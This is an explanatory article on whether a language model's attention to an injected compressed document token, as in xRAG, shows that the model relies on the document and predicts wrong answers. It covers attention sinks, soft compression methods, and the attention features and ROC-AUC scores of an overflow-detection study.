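# Attention to injected context tokens as a sign of reliance and of wrong answers in language models

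## Injected tokens and how a model attends to them

A language model writes text one piece at a time, predicting each piece from everything before it. Its answers draw on the numbers it learned in training and on the input. Developers often add information to the input, such as an encyclopedia passage placed before the user's question, so that the model can answer about things its training missed or covered badly. They usually add the passage as ordinary text, but they can also represent the whole passage with one or a few learned vectors (lists of numbers) that no person can read. Any text or vector added this way is an injected token. A vector that stands for a longer text is a compressed token.

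Some systems compress a document into a single token and give it to a language model along with a question. Whoever runs such a system would like to know whether the model used the document, and whether its answer is wrong, without looking up the truth each time. The model's attention weights seem a natural place to check. The model computes them anyway, and they set how much each position in the input draws on each earlier one. Little weight on the compressed token might mean that the model ignored the document and answered from memory. Belikova, Rozhevskii and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Overflow in Compressed Token Representations for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tried this on xRAG, which compresses documents this way. They treated attention to the compressed token as a measure of the model's reliance on it, and tested whether it predicts overflow, where the model answers correctly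 from the full text but wrongly from its compressed form. How far one can trust this measure depends on what the weights and the token are, since the word "attention" doesn't quite describe either.

### How attention works

The model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each one a vector. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, and one run through the whole stack is called a forward pass. In each layer, an attention step moves information between positions, and a small network then transforms the vector at each position separately. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues note in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) that attention is the only part of the architecture that moves information between positions. So anything a document contributes to an answer must pass through attention in at least one layer. This is the best reason to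 think that attention weights could reveal something about that contribution.

The mechanism comes from Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*. At each position the model multiplies the current vector by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. To update position $i$, it takes the dot product of $i$'s query with the key of every position $j$ that $i$ may see (it multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up), divides by the square root of the key's length $d$, and puts the resulting scores through the softmax function:

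$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d})}$$

The weights $a_{ij}$ are positive and sum to 1 for each position $i$. For example, three visible positions with scores of 2, 1 and 0 get weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The model then multiplies each value vector by its weight, sums the results, multiplies the sum by another learned matrix, and adds the product to the vector at position $i$.

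The restriction $m \le i$ is the causal mask, which lets each position attend only to itself and earlier positions. When a document comes before the question, every question and answer position can attend to the document's tokens, but those tokens cannot attend to the question. Their keys and values are therefore the same whatever the user asks, and the model can relate the document to the question only at later positions.

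Each such computation has its own matrices and is called a head, and a layer runs several heads in parallel. The 2017 model had eight heads in each attention step; current models have hundreds or thousands in total. A model therefore produces a separate attention weight for every pair of positions in every head of every layer, and anyone who wants a single number for its attention to a document has to choose how to summarize those weights.

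Because attention weights sum to 1, the weight on a document token can fall either because its own score fell or because another token's score rose, and the weight alone doesn't distinguish the two cases. The weight also multiplies the token's value vector, so a token with a weight of 0.5 contributes almost nothing if its value vector is close to zero.

### Attention sinks

That last case is common. In *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) found that beyond its first two layers, Llama-2-7B attends heavily to the first token of the input across all heads, whatever that token is. They called such tokens attention sinks. In their explanation, the softmax makes a head's attention weights sum to 1 even when no visible token matches its query, and the spare weight goes to the first tokens because nearly every later position can attend to them.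 To test whether the content of those tokens mattered, they ran Llama-2-13B on a long book with only about a thousand tokens kept in memory. Perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) was 5,158 once the opening tokens dropped out of memory, 5.40 when the first four were kept, and 5.60 when four line breaks were kept in their place.

Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, counted a head as having a sink if the first token gets more than 0.3 of its attention on average. They found a sink in 97% of the heads in the base version of Mistral-7B and 88% in the chat version. This matters for xRAG because its smaller variant uses an instruction-tuned Mistral-7B to write the answers. Even on strings of random tokens, three quarters of the base model's heads still had a sink. In LLaMA3-8B, the first token's value vectors were much smaller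 than those of other tokens, so attention to that token changes a head's output little.

Sinks may even be useful. Barbero and colleagues found that almost 80% of the attention in Llama 405B goes to the first token on a typical prompt. They argue that this lets a head do almost nothing, which keeps a deep network from blending all its positions together. One head they examined in Gemma 7B attends sharply to an apostrophe when one has just occurred, and to the first token otherwise.

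*Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, defines a sink as a token that receives high attention but carries little information, since high attention alone could simply mean that a token matters. Sinks make an injected token's share of attention hard to interpret. A few percent may be a lot, because the token competes only for the attention the sink leaves over, and a token with a large share may have become a sink itself. Raw shares also don't compare well between models, because some recent designs weaken sinks on purpose. Qwen3-Next puts a gate on the attention output, while GPT-OSS and MiMo-V2-Flash include a learned bias that absorbs spare attention weight.

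### Kinds of injected token

Most injected tokens come from retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. A retriever searches a collection for documents relevant to the question, and a language model, called the generator, reads the question and documents and writes the answer. In the simplest version, the injected tokens are the words of the documents. Researchers are interested in compressing the documents because long inputs are slow to process. Guo, Zhang and Ren (2026), in *Compression Beyond the Uncompressed*, measured a wait of about 0.4 seconds before the first word of an answer with five retrieved documents, and 4.8 seconds with thirty.

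Hard compression shortens the documents by cutting or summarising them, but keeps them as text. A person can still read the result and any generator can take it, but the generator has to process the shortened text again for every question. According to *AdaMem* (2026), this limits how far such methods can compress. Soft compression replaces the text with a small number of compressed tokens. If the compressor doesn't use the question as input, an operator can compute these tokens once for each document and store them, but they may lack information that a later question needs.

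Gist tokens, or memory tokens, are one form of soft compression. The model processes a stretch of text with some special tokens inserted, then drops the text and keeps only what it computed at the special tokens. Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Silver Bullet or a Compromise for Full Attention?*, distinguish designs by what they keep. Some keep the last layer's vectors and feed them back in as if they were input tokens. Others keep the keys and values from every layer, so that later text attends to them directly. Deng and colleagues tested how much of the wording survives by training a second model to reconstruct the original text from the gist tokens. It recovered 77% of the tokens at a compression of 4 to 1, but only 10% at 32 to 1. The OneRec Team's *Kwai Summary Attention Technical Report* (2026) describes a model with a similar method built into its architecture. A learned summary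 token follows every chunk of text, and later text attends to nearby chunks in full and to distant ones only through their summaries.

Soft prompts enter the generator in the same form as compressed tokens but have a different purpose. *Logical Judgments Under Pressure* (2026) gives the standard construction, in which a short sequence of vectors $p_1, \dots, p_m$ goes in front of the embedded prompt and training adjusts those vectors while the model's parameters stay fixed. The vectors need not lie near the vector of any real word. *Progressive Cramming* (2026) distinguishes soft prompts, which normally encode a task, such as a way of answering, from compressed tokens, which have to encode the contents of a particular text. Asking whether a model "used the document" makes no sense when the vectors encode no document. But both kinds of vector affect the answer through the same mechanism, so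 experiments on soft prompts have some bearing on compressed tokens.

Projected document embeddings are the remaining kind. They begin with a vector that the retrieval system already has.

### xRAG

Many retrievers use a separate embedding model to turn each passage and each question into a single vector, then return the passages whose vectors are close to the question's. Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *xRAG*, reasoned that a passage's vector already holds much of the passage's content, and that a language model could learn to take the vector as input the way other models take images.

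xRAG retrieves passages from a 2021 copy of Wikipedia, cut into about 37 million passages averaging 180 tokens. It takes the embedding $E$ of the top-ranked passage for a question, which is 4,096 numbers long in the default set-up. A two-layer neural network, the projector $\mathbf{W}$, maps $E$ to a vector of the kind that the generator uses for its own tokens. That vector, $\mathbf{W}(E)$, enters the generator's input together with the question, so the document takes up one position instead of some 175. Training changes only the projector, which is 0.46% the size of Mistral-7B, and leaves the embedding model and the generator frozen. Because the generator's query, key and value matrices don't adapt to the new kind of token, the projector has to learn to produce vectors that the existing heads will attend to.

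Training has two stages. In the first, paraphrase pretraining, the generator receives $\mathbf{W}(E)$ with an instruction to restate it, and the projector learns to make the original passage $d_1, d_2, \dots$ probable:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{nll}} = -\sum_i \log p(d_i \mid \mathbf{W}(E), \text{instruction}, d_{<i})$$

Cheng and colleagues used up to two million passages for this and varied the instruction. The generator receives the true earlier words $d_{<i}$ at each step, so the vector helps only by adding information that those words don't provide.

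The second stage, instruction tuning, trains the projector to support question answering as well as restatement. It uses about 955,000 examples of reading comprehension, open question answering and summarisation, and has two objectives. The first is again to make the reference answer probable. The second is self-distillation, in which the same frozen generator reads the full text and the projector learns to bring the answer probabilities from the compressed token close to those from the text, as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. The total loss is $\mathcal{L}_{\text{nll}} + \alpha \mathcal{L}_{\text{kl}}$, with $\alpha = 2$. Over four question-answering datasets, the finished system averaged 44.6 with Mistral-7B, against 39.0 without the paraphrase stage and 37.9 without the instruction stage.

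Their main test used six datasets. The averages below cover all of them; the single columns show where the gap opens.

| Mistral-7B with | Document tokens | TriviaQA | HotpotQA | FactKG | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no retrieval | 0 | 57.08 | 27.02 | 54.78 | 36.54 |
| one keyword from the document | 1 | 58.49 | 26.62 | 59.56 | 37.49 |
| xRAG | 1 | 65.77 | 34.05 | 63.08 | 42.46 |
| full text | 175.1 | 65.88 | 38.79 | 67.76 | 43.63 |

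On average, xRAG keeps about five sixths of the gain from the full text. It keeps almost all of the gain on TriviaQA, whose questions usually depend on one fact, but only about 60% on HotpotQA, whose questions need several steps of reasoning. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the training data lacked this kind of reasoning example, and HotpotQA is not in their list of training sets.

The near-parity in the 2024 table can't be assumed to hold in other set-ups. Guo and colleagues later retested xRAG on Mistral-7B with five retrieved documents per question, using another language model to judge the answers. xRAG averaged 49.0, compared with 70.5 for the full text and 72.5 for their own compressor at 16 to 1. The test is somewhat unfair to xRAG, because its developers had only considered a single document, but the 21-point gap with the full text is large.

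### Resilience and boost

Mistral-7B correctly answers 37% of the questions in the four question-answering datasets without any document. When it gets one of these questions right with a compressed token present, the token may not have contributed to the answer. Accuracy alone therefore doesn't show whether the model relied on the token, which matters when interpreting the model's attention to it.

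Cheng and colleagues split the score in two for this reason. The resilience rate is the share of questions that stay right, among those the generator answered correctly without retrieval. The boost rate is the share that become right, among those it had answered wrongly. A generator that ignored its injected token completely would have a resilience of 100% and a boost of zero. For xRAG on Mistral-7B the averages are 82.3% and 22.2%, and for the full text 74.1% and 29.5%. Applied to a thousand questions, those rates come to roughly this:

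| Out of 1,000 questions | xRAG | Full text |
|---|---|---|
| right without the document, still right with it | 306 | 276 |
| right without it, wrong with it | 66 | 96 |
| wrong without it, right with it | 139 | 185 |
| wrong both ways | 489 | 443 |

The generator also gets about 69% of xRAG's right answers (306 of 445) right from memory. The full text corrects more wrong answers but also turns more right answers wrong, typically when the retriever has fetched a misleading passage. Cheng and colleagues count xRAG's higher resilience as robustness, and it is, but a token with less influence overall would produce the same pattern. They caution that high resilience does not necessarily mean that the generator ignores the document. The boost rate supports this, because an ignored token would correct no answers and xRAG's corrects 139 in a thousand, though the full text corrects many more.

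### What "relies on" can mean

"The model relies on a token" can mean that the model attends to the token, that the token changes the answer, or that the token is the reason the answer is right. People easily confuse these meanings, but the evidence so far shows that they differ.

Anyone with access to a model's internals can read its attention weights from one forward pass. Finding out whether a token changes the answer takes a second run with the token removed, altered or hidden. Reliance, in the strict sense, is the degree to which the answer would change if the injected information were different or absent. Attention sinks show that a model can attend to a token without relying much on its content, and that removing a token and altering it are different tests. In experiments by Xiao and colleagues, removing the first four tokens severely degraded the model's predictions, while replacing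 them with line breaks had little effect, which shows that the model depended on having something in those positions but very little on the content.

A causal test can also show which route the influence takes. *Composable Soft-Prompt Distillation of RL Experts* (2026) reports such a test for a soft prompt that improves a GPT-OSS model's mathematics. The soft prompt could affect the answer directly, if answer positions attend to it, or indirectly, if question positions attend to it and answer positions then attend to them. When only the answer positions could attend to the soft prompt, about 80% of its benefit remained, so measuring only the attention from question positions would have missed the main route. That soft prompt carried a skill rather than a document, so the proportions may differ for a compressed passage, but whether the direct route dominates needs to be checked in each case.

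The last sense requires still more. In the table above, the token changed the 66 answers that xRAG spoils as much as the 139 that it repairs, but only the 139 are clear cases of a right answer that needed the token. Even among the 306, the token may have contributed to the answer, although the model could have fallen back on memory. A generator can rely heavily on its document and be wrong because of it, so even a perfect measure of reliance would detect errors imperfectly.

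### How to score a detector

Studies in this area mostly use the ROC-AUC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) to report how well a signal finds wrong answers. The detector gives more suspect answers higher scores, and the ROC-AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer scores above a randomly chosen right one. For example, if two wrong answers score 0.8 and 0.4 and three right ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, there are six pairs of one wrong and one right answer. The wrong answer scores higher in every pair except 0.4 against 0.6, so the ROC-AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A value of 1 means perfect ranking and 0.5 means guessing. Belikova and colleagues got between 0.61 and 0.63 from attention features on three datasets, so their classifier puts an overflow case and a non-overflow case in the right order about 62 times in 100.

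ROC-AUC needs no cut-off between "suspect" and "fine", and it does not depend on how common errors are. For the same reason, it gives little indication of how many alarms will be false. Suppose 10 answers in 100 are wrong, and a detector with an ROC-AUC above 0.8 flags 8 of them along with 18 of the 90 correct ones. Then 18 of its 26 alarms are false.

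## How attention to an injected token is measured

Mistral-7B has 32 layers with 32 heads each, so in xRAG every position in the question produces 1,024 weights on the compressed token. Measuring attention mostly involves choosing how to reduce these weights to a few numbers that a detector can use. These choices are easier to judge after looking at a single head, where the arithmetic is exact.

### One head

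Take one position in the question and one head. The position can see a set $P$ of injected tokens and a set $C$ of other tokens, such as the instructions and the question so far. Write $s_j$ for the score of token $j$ before the softmax. The head's output is the weighted average of all the value vectors:

$$o = \frac{\sum_{j \in P} e^{s_j} v_j + \sum_{j \in C} e^{s_j} v_j}{Z_P + Z_C}, \qquad Z_P = \sum_{j \in P} e^{s_j}, \quad Z_C = \sum_{j \in C} e^{s_j}$$

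Let $o_P$ be the output the head would give if it could see only the injected tokens, which is the first sum divided by $Z_P$. Let $o_C$ be the same for the other tokens. Substituting these gives

$$o = (1-\lambda)\, o_C + \lambda\, o_P, \qquad \lambda = \frac{Z_P}{Z_P + Z_C}$$

He, Ma and colleagues (2021) derived this identity in *Towards a Unified View of Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning* for prefix tuning, a method that puts learned keys and values in front of the text in every layer. The number $\lambda$ is the attention mass on the injected tokens, meaning the sum of their attention weights. *Fast KV Compaction via Attention Matching* (Zweiger, Fu and colleagues, 2026) instead uses "attention mass" for $Z_P$, which depends only on the query and the injected tokens, whereas $\lambda$ also depends on the other tokens the position can attend to.

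If one injected token has a score of 1 and four other tokens have scores of 0, then $Z_P = e \approx 2.718$ and $Z_C = 4$, so $\lambda = 2.718/6.718 \approx 0.40$. Adding the injected token lowers the weight of each of the other four from 0.25 to about 0.15. All four weights are multiplied by $1-\lambda$, so the ratios among them stay the same.

Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023) showed in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* that a prefix can therefore take attention away from the text but cannot, within a layer, change which word of the text a head attends to most. Their example was a small transformer trained to sort numbers in ascending order. Full fine-tuning could teach it to sort in descending order, but prefix tuning could not, because the attention head still attended to the smallest numbers first. This result simplifies measurement, because $\lambda$ alone describes how the injected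 tokens change the other weights in that head.

It doesn't describe what they do to the output. Subtracting $o_C$ from both sides of the identity gives

$$o - o_C = \lambda\,(o_P - o_C)$$

so the change in the output is the mass times the difference between what the injected tokens supply and what the head would have produced without them. To see how much this matters, keep $\lambda$ at 0.40 and let the values be single numbers, with the other four tokens averaging 2. If the injected token's value is also 2, the output stays at 2. If it is 10, the output rises to 5.2. If it is 0, the output falls to 1.2, so even a token that contributes nothing has an effect, because it reduces what the head takes from everything else. The same mass can therefore go with a large effect or none. A researcher who has the weights usually has the value vectors too, and could compute the whole product, but the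 features that Belikova and colleagues used contain only the weights.

### One compressed token against many text tokens

When there is only one injected token, $o_P$ is its value vector $v$. If the compressed token comes first, the causal mask keeps $v$ the same for every question. Within a head, the question can therefore change the size of the document's direct contribution through $\lambda$, but not its direction. Petrov and colleagues found the same for a prefix of length one.

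With 175 tokens of retrieved text, a head can put its weight on a date for one question and on a surname for another, so it may draw quite different information from the passage even when $\lambda$ is the same. In xRAG, for a given document and head, $\lambda$ is the only part of the token's direct contribution that varies with the question, so it is a better summary there than in ordinary retrieval. It is less useful for comparing documents, because each document has its own $v$.

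Several compressed tokens could restore some of that choice, but they may not in practice. Petrov and colleagues found that trained prefixes of several vectors received nearly constant attention at each position regardless of the input. They suggest that each vector has to both attract attention through its key and set the direction of the change through its value. Compressed documents may behave differently, because these prefixes encoded tasks, and a task calls for much the same treatment of every input. The argument also fails if the injected tokens can attend to the question. In *Prefix-Propagation*, Li, Aitken and colleagues (2023) gave a document classifier prefixes that attend to the text and change from layer to layer, so their values depend on the input.

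The number of injected tokens directly affects their attention mass. Suppose a question position sees 25 other tokens, and every token has the same score. A passage of 175 text tokens then receives 175/200 of the attention, or 0.875. If one compressed token replaces the passage, it receives only 1/26, or 0.038, even though all the scores are still equal. To receive 0.875, the single token would need a score higher than the others by $\ln 175 \approx 5.2$.

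Zweiger and colleagues met this problem when they replaced the stored keys and values of a long context with a much smaller set. They point out that no choice of keys can fully solve it. If the query is the zero vector, every score is 0 whatever the keys are, so 175 keys have an unnormalised mass of 175 and one key has a mass of 1. They therefore add a fixed bias to each remaining key's score. *Latent Compaction with Test-Time Training* (2026) does the same, and a bias of $b$ multiplies a token's unnormalised weight by $e^b$. *Folding Attention Biases into Keys Makes Compacted KV Caches Run on Standard Kernels* (2026) treats a key with weight $w$ as $w$ copies of itself, with a bias of $\log w$ that must lie between −3 and 3. One key can therefore stand for at most about 20 tokens, far fewer than the 175 in the example above.

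xRAG adds no bias of this kind, so any extra score has to come from the projected vector itself. According to Zweiger and colleagues, methods that only drop or merge tokens, without a bias, systematically understate what the compacted text should contribute. xRAG's projector is trained, and could in principle learn to make up some of the difference, but a comparison of raw mass between xRAG and full text would still mislead. A mass of 0.10 would be tiny for a 175-token passage, yet for a single token among 25 others it is more than twice an equal share.

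### Several layers

The identity from He and colleagues describes keys and values inserted at every layer, while a compressed token enters only once, at the input. The same algebra applies to both. *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows that a learned vector placed before the text in a causal model acts as a prefix in every layer, with keys and values that the model computes from the vector. In a numerical test on a three-layer model, the input vector and the equivalent layer-by-layer prefix agreed to within rounding error when the text had the same position numbers in both.

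The meaning of $o_C$ changes after the first layer. Suppose a word in the question attends to the compressed token in layer 5. From then on, that word's vector carries some information from the document, and another position can pick it up in layer 20 by attending to the word. The attention mass on the compressed token in layer 20 could be close to zero while the document still shapes the output. The identity compares each head with and without the injected token, given inputs that the document may already have altered, rather than comparing the whole model with and without the document.

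The fixed ratios hold only within a layer, for given inputs. As Li, Yang and colleagues note, prefixes in lower layers change the queries, keys and values of higher ones, so the attention pattern across a whole network can shift. This helps reconcile the view that prefixes cannot change attention patterns with the findings of *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025). *PrefixMemory-Tuning* reports that prefixes change these patterns considerably in practice, and more so as they get longer, and presents this as evidence against that view.

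In a few designs, injected tokens take no attention weight from the other tokens. According to the same atlas, LLaMA-Adapter applies a separate softmax to its learned tokens and adds the result through a learned gate. Anyone studying the learned tokens' influence would therefore have to look at the gate instead of $\lambda$.

### The three statistics of the overflow study

Belikova and colleagues ran the generator on each question with its compressed token and computed three kinds of feature from the attention weights. The main one is the mean mass from question positions. For layer $\ell$ and head $h$,

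$$\bar{a}^{(\ell,h)} = \frac{\lambda_1 + \lambda_2 + \dots + \lambda_n}{n}$$

where $n$ is the number of question positions and $\lambda_i$ is the mass that the $i$-th of them gives to the compressed tokens in that head. With xRAG each $\lambda_i$ is a single attention weight. The formula gives one number per head, and the study then reduces these numbers to their mean, maximum, minimum and standard deviation.

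The definition covers all layers, but Belikova and colleagues' reported results use only the middle layer, the last layer, or both. The middle layer is probably the 16th, because the group's released detector, s-nlp's *xRAG Compression Probe*, uses hidden vectors (not attention) from the 16th and last layers. If so, the attention features draw on at most 64 of the model's 1,024 heads and would miss a head in layer 5 that attends directly to the injected token.

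The four summaries are there because a mean can hide a lot. Here are two made-up cases with four heads each:

| Masses in the four heads | Mean | Maximum | Minimum | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02, 0.04, 0.60, 0.02 | 0.17 | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.25 |
| 0.17, 0.17, 0.17, 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0 |

In the top row, one head attends mainly to the document and the others give it almost no attention, while in the bottom row every head gives it moderate attention. A detector that used only the mean across heads could not distinguish the two rows.

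The next feature is a ratio of attention on compressed tokens to attention on everything else:

$$r = \frac{\bar{a}_{\text{xRAG}}}{\bar{a}_{\text{non-xRAG}}}$$

Belikova and colleagues intend the ratio to show whether the model prefers the compressed token or relies more on other context. They don't say whether the denominator is a sum or a mean over the other tokens, and the ratio's meaning depends on which it is.

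If the denominator is the sum of the attention to all other tokens, it equals $1-a$ for a head with mass $a$, because the weights add up to 1. The ratio is then $a/(1-a)$, which rises whenever $a$ rises, so for a single head it ranks the examples exactly as the mass does and adds no information. With several heads, the order of operations matters. Dividing after averaging gives $0.17/0.83 \approx 0.20$ for both rows of the table. Dividing within each head and then averaging gives 0.40 for the top row and 0.20 for the bottom one, since the head at 0.60 contributes a ratio of 1.5. This second version responds to the spread across heads, but the standard deviation already measures that.

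The ratio is more useful if its denominator is a mean, because it then compares the compressed token with an average other token. In the example where all scores are equal, one compressed token has a mass of 0.038 among 25 other tokens and 0.020 among 50. The sum version of the ratio also falls, from 0.04 to 0.02. The mean version stays at 1, which is correct because the compressed token gets the same attention as each of the others.

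The last feature is the entropy of each question position's attention:

$$\text{Ent}_i = -\sum_j a_{ij} \log a_{ij}$$

Entropy is zero when all the weight falls on one token and highest when the weight is evenly spread. Belikova and colleagues suggest that high entropy could signal uncertainty or a lack of relevant information, and that low entropy indicates attention focused on specific tokens. But entropy doesn't depend on which tokens those are, so it can also be low when attention is focused on a sink, which probably carries no information about the question. For example, a position that gives 0.97 of its attention to a sink and spreads the rest evenly over 25 other tokens has an entropy of only 0.23, compared with 3.26 for an even spread over all 26.

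With one compressed token, the entropy of a position also splits neatly:

$$\text{Ent} = -\lambda \log \lambda - (1-\lambda)\log(1-\lambda) + (1-\lambda)\,\text{Ent}_C$$

Here $\text{Ent}_C$ is the entropy over the other tokens after rescaling their weights to sum to 1. The first two terms depend only on $\lambda$, so any information that entropy adds beyond the mass is about how the head spreads its attention over the instructions and the question. That might well help to predict errors, for example if a question is confusing, but it isn't evidence about the model's use of the document.

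### Which positions to measure from

Belikova and colleagues describe their attention features as capturing how the model uses compressed tokens during generation, but the formula averages over question positions, all of which the model processes before it writes the first word of the answer. The features can therefore be computed in one pass over the input, without waiting for the answer. However, they only measure how the document affects the model's reading of the question, and the document can also affect the answer in other ways.

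Averaging over the question also dilutes any position that matters more than the rest. Suppose a question has twelve tokens, and in some head the final one gives the compressed token a weight of 0.50 while the other eleven each give it 0.02. The average is 0.06, the same as if all twelve had given it 0.06. Zweiger and colleagues ranked stored keys by the attention each received from many queries, and found the root mean square (square the weights, average them, take the square root) more robust than either the mean or the maximum. It gives 0.15 in the uneven case and 0.06 in the even one, and unlike the maximum, it doesn't depend on a single position. They were choosing which keys to keep rather than predicting errors, but the root mean square would be easy to try here.

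The last layer has a more serious problem. No later layer reads its output, so the output at a question position can only predict the next token, which is already in the input. The exception is the final position of the input, from which the model predicts the first word of its answer. So when a last-layer feature averages attention weights over a twelve-token question, at least eleven of the twelve weights cannot affect the answer. They may still correlate with errors, because they reflect what earlier layers computed, but they can't show causal reliance. The middle layer doesn't have this problem, because sixteen more layers can pass the information on.

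Measuring from the final input position avoids both the dilution and the dead weights. It suits short factual answers, where the first word or two often determines the answer. But a measurement from one position is noisier than one from twelve, and the final token is often a formatting marker unrelated to the question's content.

The remaining option is to measure attention from the answer positions. This captures the direct route, which carried most of the benefit in the soft-prompt experiment on mathematics described earlier. The lookback ratio, which other researchers use to detect unsupported answers, is measured from these positions and compares attention on the context with attention on the words the model has already written. Measuring from these positions requires the finished answer. Attention is also spread over each word the model writes, so the share on the document tends to fall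 as the answer gets longer, even if the document's role stays the same.

### Pooled summaries or one feature per head

The mean, maximum, minimum and standard deviation also don't depend on which head produced which value. Moving the 0.60 in the table from the third head to the first leaves all four unchanged. This matters because heads behave differently. One head may give a compressed token 0.60 on every question because the token's key matches its queries, while another does so only when answering the question requires the document. A detector should give less weight to the constant head and more to the variable one, but pooling removes the information needed to do that.

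An experiment by Zweiger and colleagues on Qwen3-4B suggests how much attention heads differ. They cut the stored context to a twentieth of its size in every head, then varied the amount kept in one head at a time and measured how well the model predicted text. Keeping more context in a first-layer head barely changed the predictions, while keeping more in a layer-15 head improved them substantially. The ranking of heads was stable across texts and showed the same general pattern on a second dataset. The experiment used long texts rather than single compressed tokens, so the particular heads wouldn't carry over to xRAG. The stability is still encouraging, because a classifier can only learn to weight a head if that head plays a similar role across examples.

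Separate features for each head are harder to fit because there are more of them. A few hundred labelled examples are enough to fit four pooled statistics easily. The 64 heads of two layers require more examples, and 1,024 heads require still more, or a strong penalty on large coefficients, to keep the classifier from fitting chance patterns in the training data. The lookback ratio keeps one feature per head, so the approach is workable. Belikova and colleagues obtained modest scores for xRAG from pooled features, but a per-head version might do better, so their scores don't show the most that attention weights could predict.

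### Sinks and question length

Attention sinks complicate all of these numbers. One response is to leave the sink out and rescale the remaining weights to sum to 1, so that a token with mass $a$ gets $a/(1-a_{\text{sink}})$. By the fixed-ratio result, this is exactly the share the token would have within a layer if the sink were not there. Suppose the first token holds 0.80 and the compressed token shares the remaining 0.20 equally with 25 others. Its raw mass is 0.008 and its rescaled mass is 0.038, or 1/26, the same as each of the other 25 tokens. A sink also distorts the mean version of the ratio, since its very large weight raises the average to which the compressed token is compared.

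However, rescaling can be misleading for heads that are nearly inactive. If the sink holds 0.99 of the attention and the compressed token and one question word hold 0.005 each, rescaling raises the compressed token's share from 0.005 to 0.50. The head then appears to attend heavily to the document, although it contributes almost nothing. Because a large share on the sink often means that a head is inactive, it seems better to give a detector the raw mass, the rescaled mass and the share on the sink as separate features than to choose one.

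Question length confounds the raw mass. Suppose an input has ten instruction tokens, then the compressed token, then the question, and every visible token has the same score. The first question position attends to twelve tokens, including itself, and gives the compressed token 1/12 of its attention. The tenth gives it 1/21. The average mass is 0.063 over a ten-token question but 0.043 over a thirty-token question, about a third lower. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* likewise notes that a prefix's share of attention becomes small when the input is long.

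Longer questions may well be harder when they involve several steps. If they are, low attention would be associated with wrong answers even if the model used every document equally well. The difficulty features that Belikova and colleagues compute include the document's length, predictability and redundancy, but not the question's length.

Sinks weaken this effect. If the first token has an unnormalised weight of 100 and every other token has a weight of 1, going from 25 to 50 ordinary tokens lowers the compressed token's mass by only about 17%, because the sink makes up most of the denominator in both cases. Without the sink, the mass falls by almost half. Removing sinks therefore makes the mass easier to interpret but more sensitive to question length. The simplest safeguard is to train a detector on question length alone and see how much of the attention detector's score it can match.

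## Whether attention shows that the model relies on a token

A detector built on attention mass assumes that a model relies more on the compressed token when it attends to the token more. In 2019, researchers debated a similar assumption, that the attention weights over the words of a text show which words produced a prediction. They worked mostly with small models that have a single attention layer, so only part of that debate applies to xRAG. Later experiments on large models test reliance more directly by blocking attention to a token and measuring how the output changes. In one of them, the layers that attended most to a compressed token hardly affected the result. But there is also good evidence that attention weights can predict the effect of removing text, if one first learns which heads to count.

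### The 2019 dispute

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, reasoned that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of which words matter, and changing the weights should change the prediction. Their main models process a text with a recurrent network that runs over the words in both directions, so each word's vector also carries information about the surrounding words. An attention layer then takes a weighted average of these vectors, and a final layer makes the prediction.

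"Attention is not Explanation" tested whether the words a model attends to most are also the ones that most affect its output. It removed each word in turn, recorded how much the output changed, and compared the resulting ranking with the attention ranking using Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings match and 0 when they are unrelated. The average was about 0.30 on film reviews and 0.16 on questions about news articles. The paper also searched for attention weights that differed as much as possible from the model's own but changed the output by no more than 0.01 (0.05 for question answering), and it often found some. In one scathing film review, the model attended strongly to "waste", but alternative weights that favoured "was" gave the same prediction. The main exception was recognising diabetes in hospital notes. A few words probably decide the positive cases there, and moving attention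 away from them did change the output.

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested a weaker claim, that attention weights rank the inputs to the attention layer by importance, whatever those inputs contain. They set chosen weights to zero, rescaled the others to sum to 1 and reran the final layer. Erasing the most attended item usually changed the output more than erasing a random one, so the weights did carry some information. But in their main recurrent model, erasing the most attended item left the decision unchanged in at least 84% of cases on each of four datasets. They also erased items one after another until the decision changed. This often took fewer erasures when they ranked the items by gradient (how fast the output changes as a weight changes) than when they ranked them by attention.

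Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter replied the same year. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) reports that they argued these results don't rule out attention as an explanation, and that they proposed four tests of when it can serve as one. *A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning* (2022) reports that the adversarial weights perform less reliably than learned ones, and concludes that the case against attention was not proved. Jain and Wallace had conceded that their model might be unlikely to produce such weights. If so, the weights are weaker evidence against attention as an explanation.

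### Which objections carry over

In their 2019 papers, Jain and Wallace and Serrano and Smith suspected that the recurrent network was much of the reason attention was a poor guide to which words the model relied on. A recurrent network mixes information from other words into each position before the attention layer, so the weight on a position doesn't reflect only the word there. When Jain and Wallace replaced it with a network that processes each word separately, the agreement between attention and gradients on film reviews rose from 0.37 to about 0.65. Serrano and Smith likewise found attention roughly as good as gradients in models that don't mix the words before the attention layer.

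If a compressed token comes before the question, the causal mask keeps the question out of the token's vector, so attention to that position is attention to the document (and to any instructions in front of it). But question positions pick up document content in early layers, so attention to the compressed token in later layers can understate the document's role.

The objection that attention picks out the wrong words matters less here, because the question is whether the model used the document at all. Summing the attention weights over a passage removes any error about which of its words mattered, and a compressed token has no individual words to rank.

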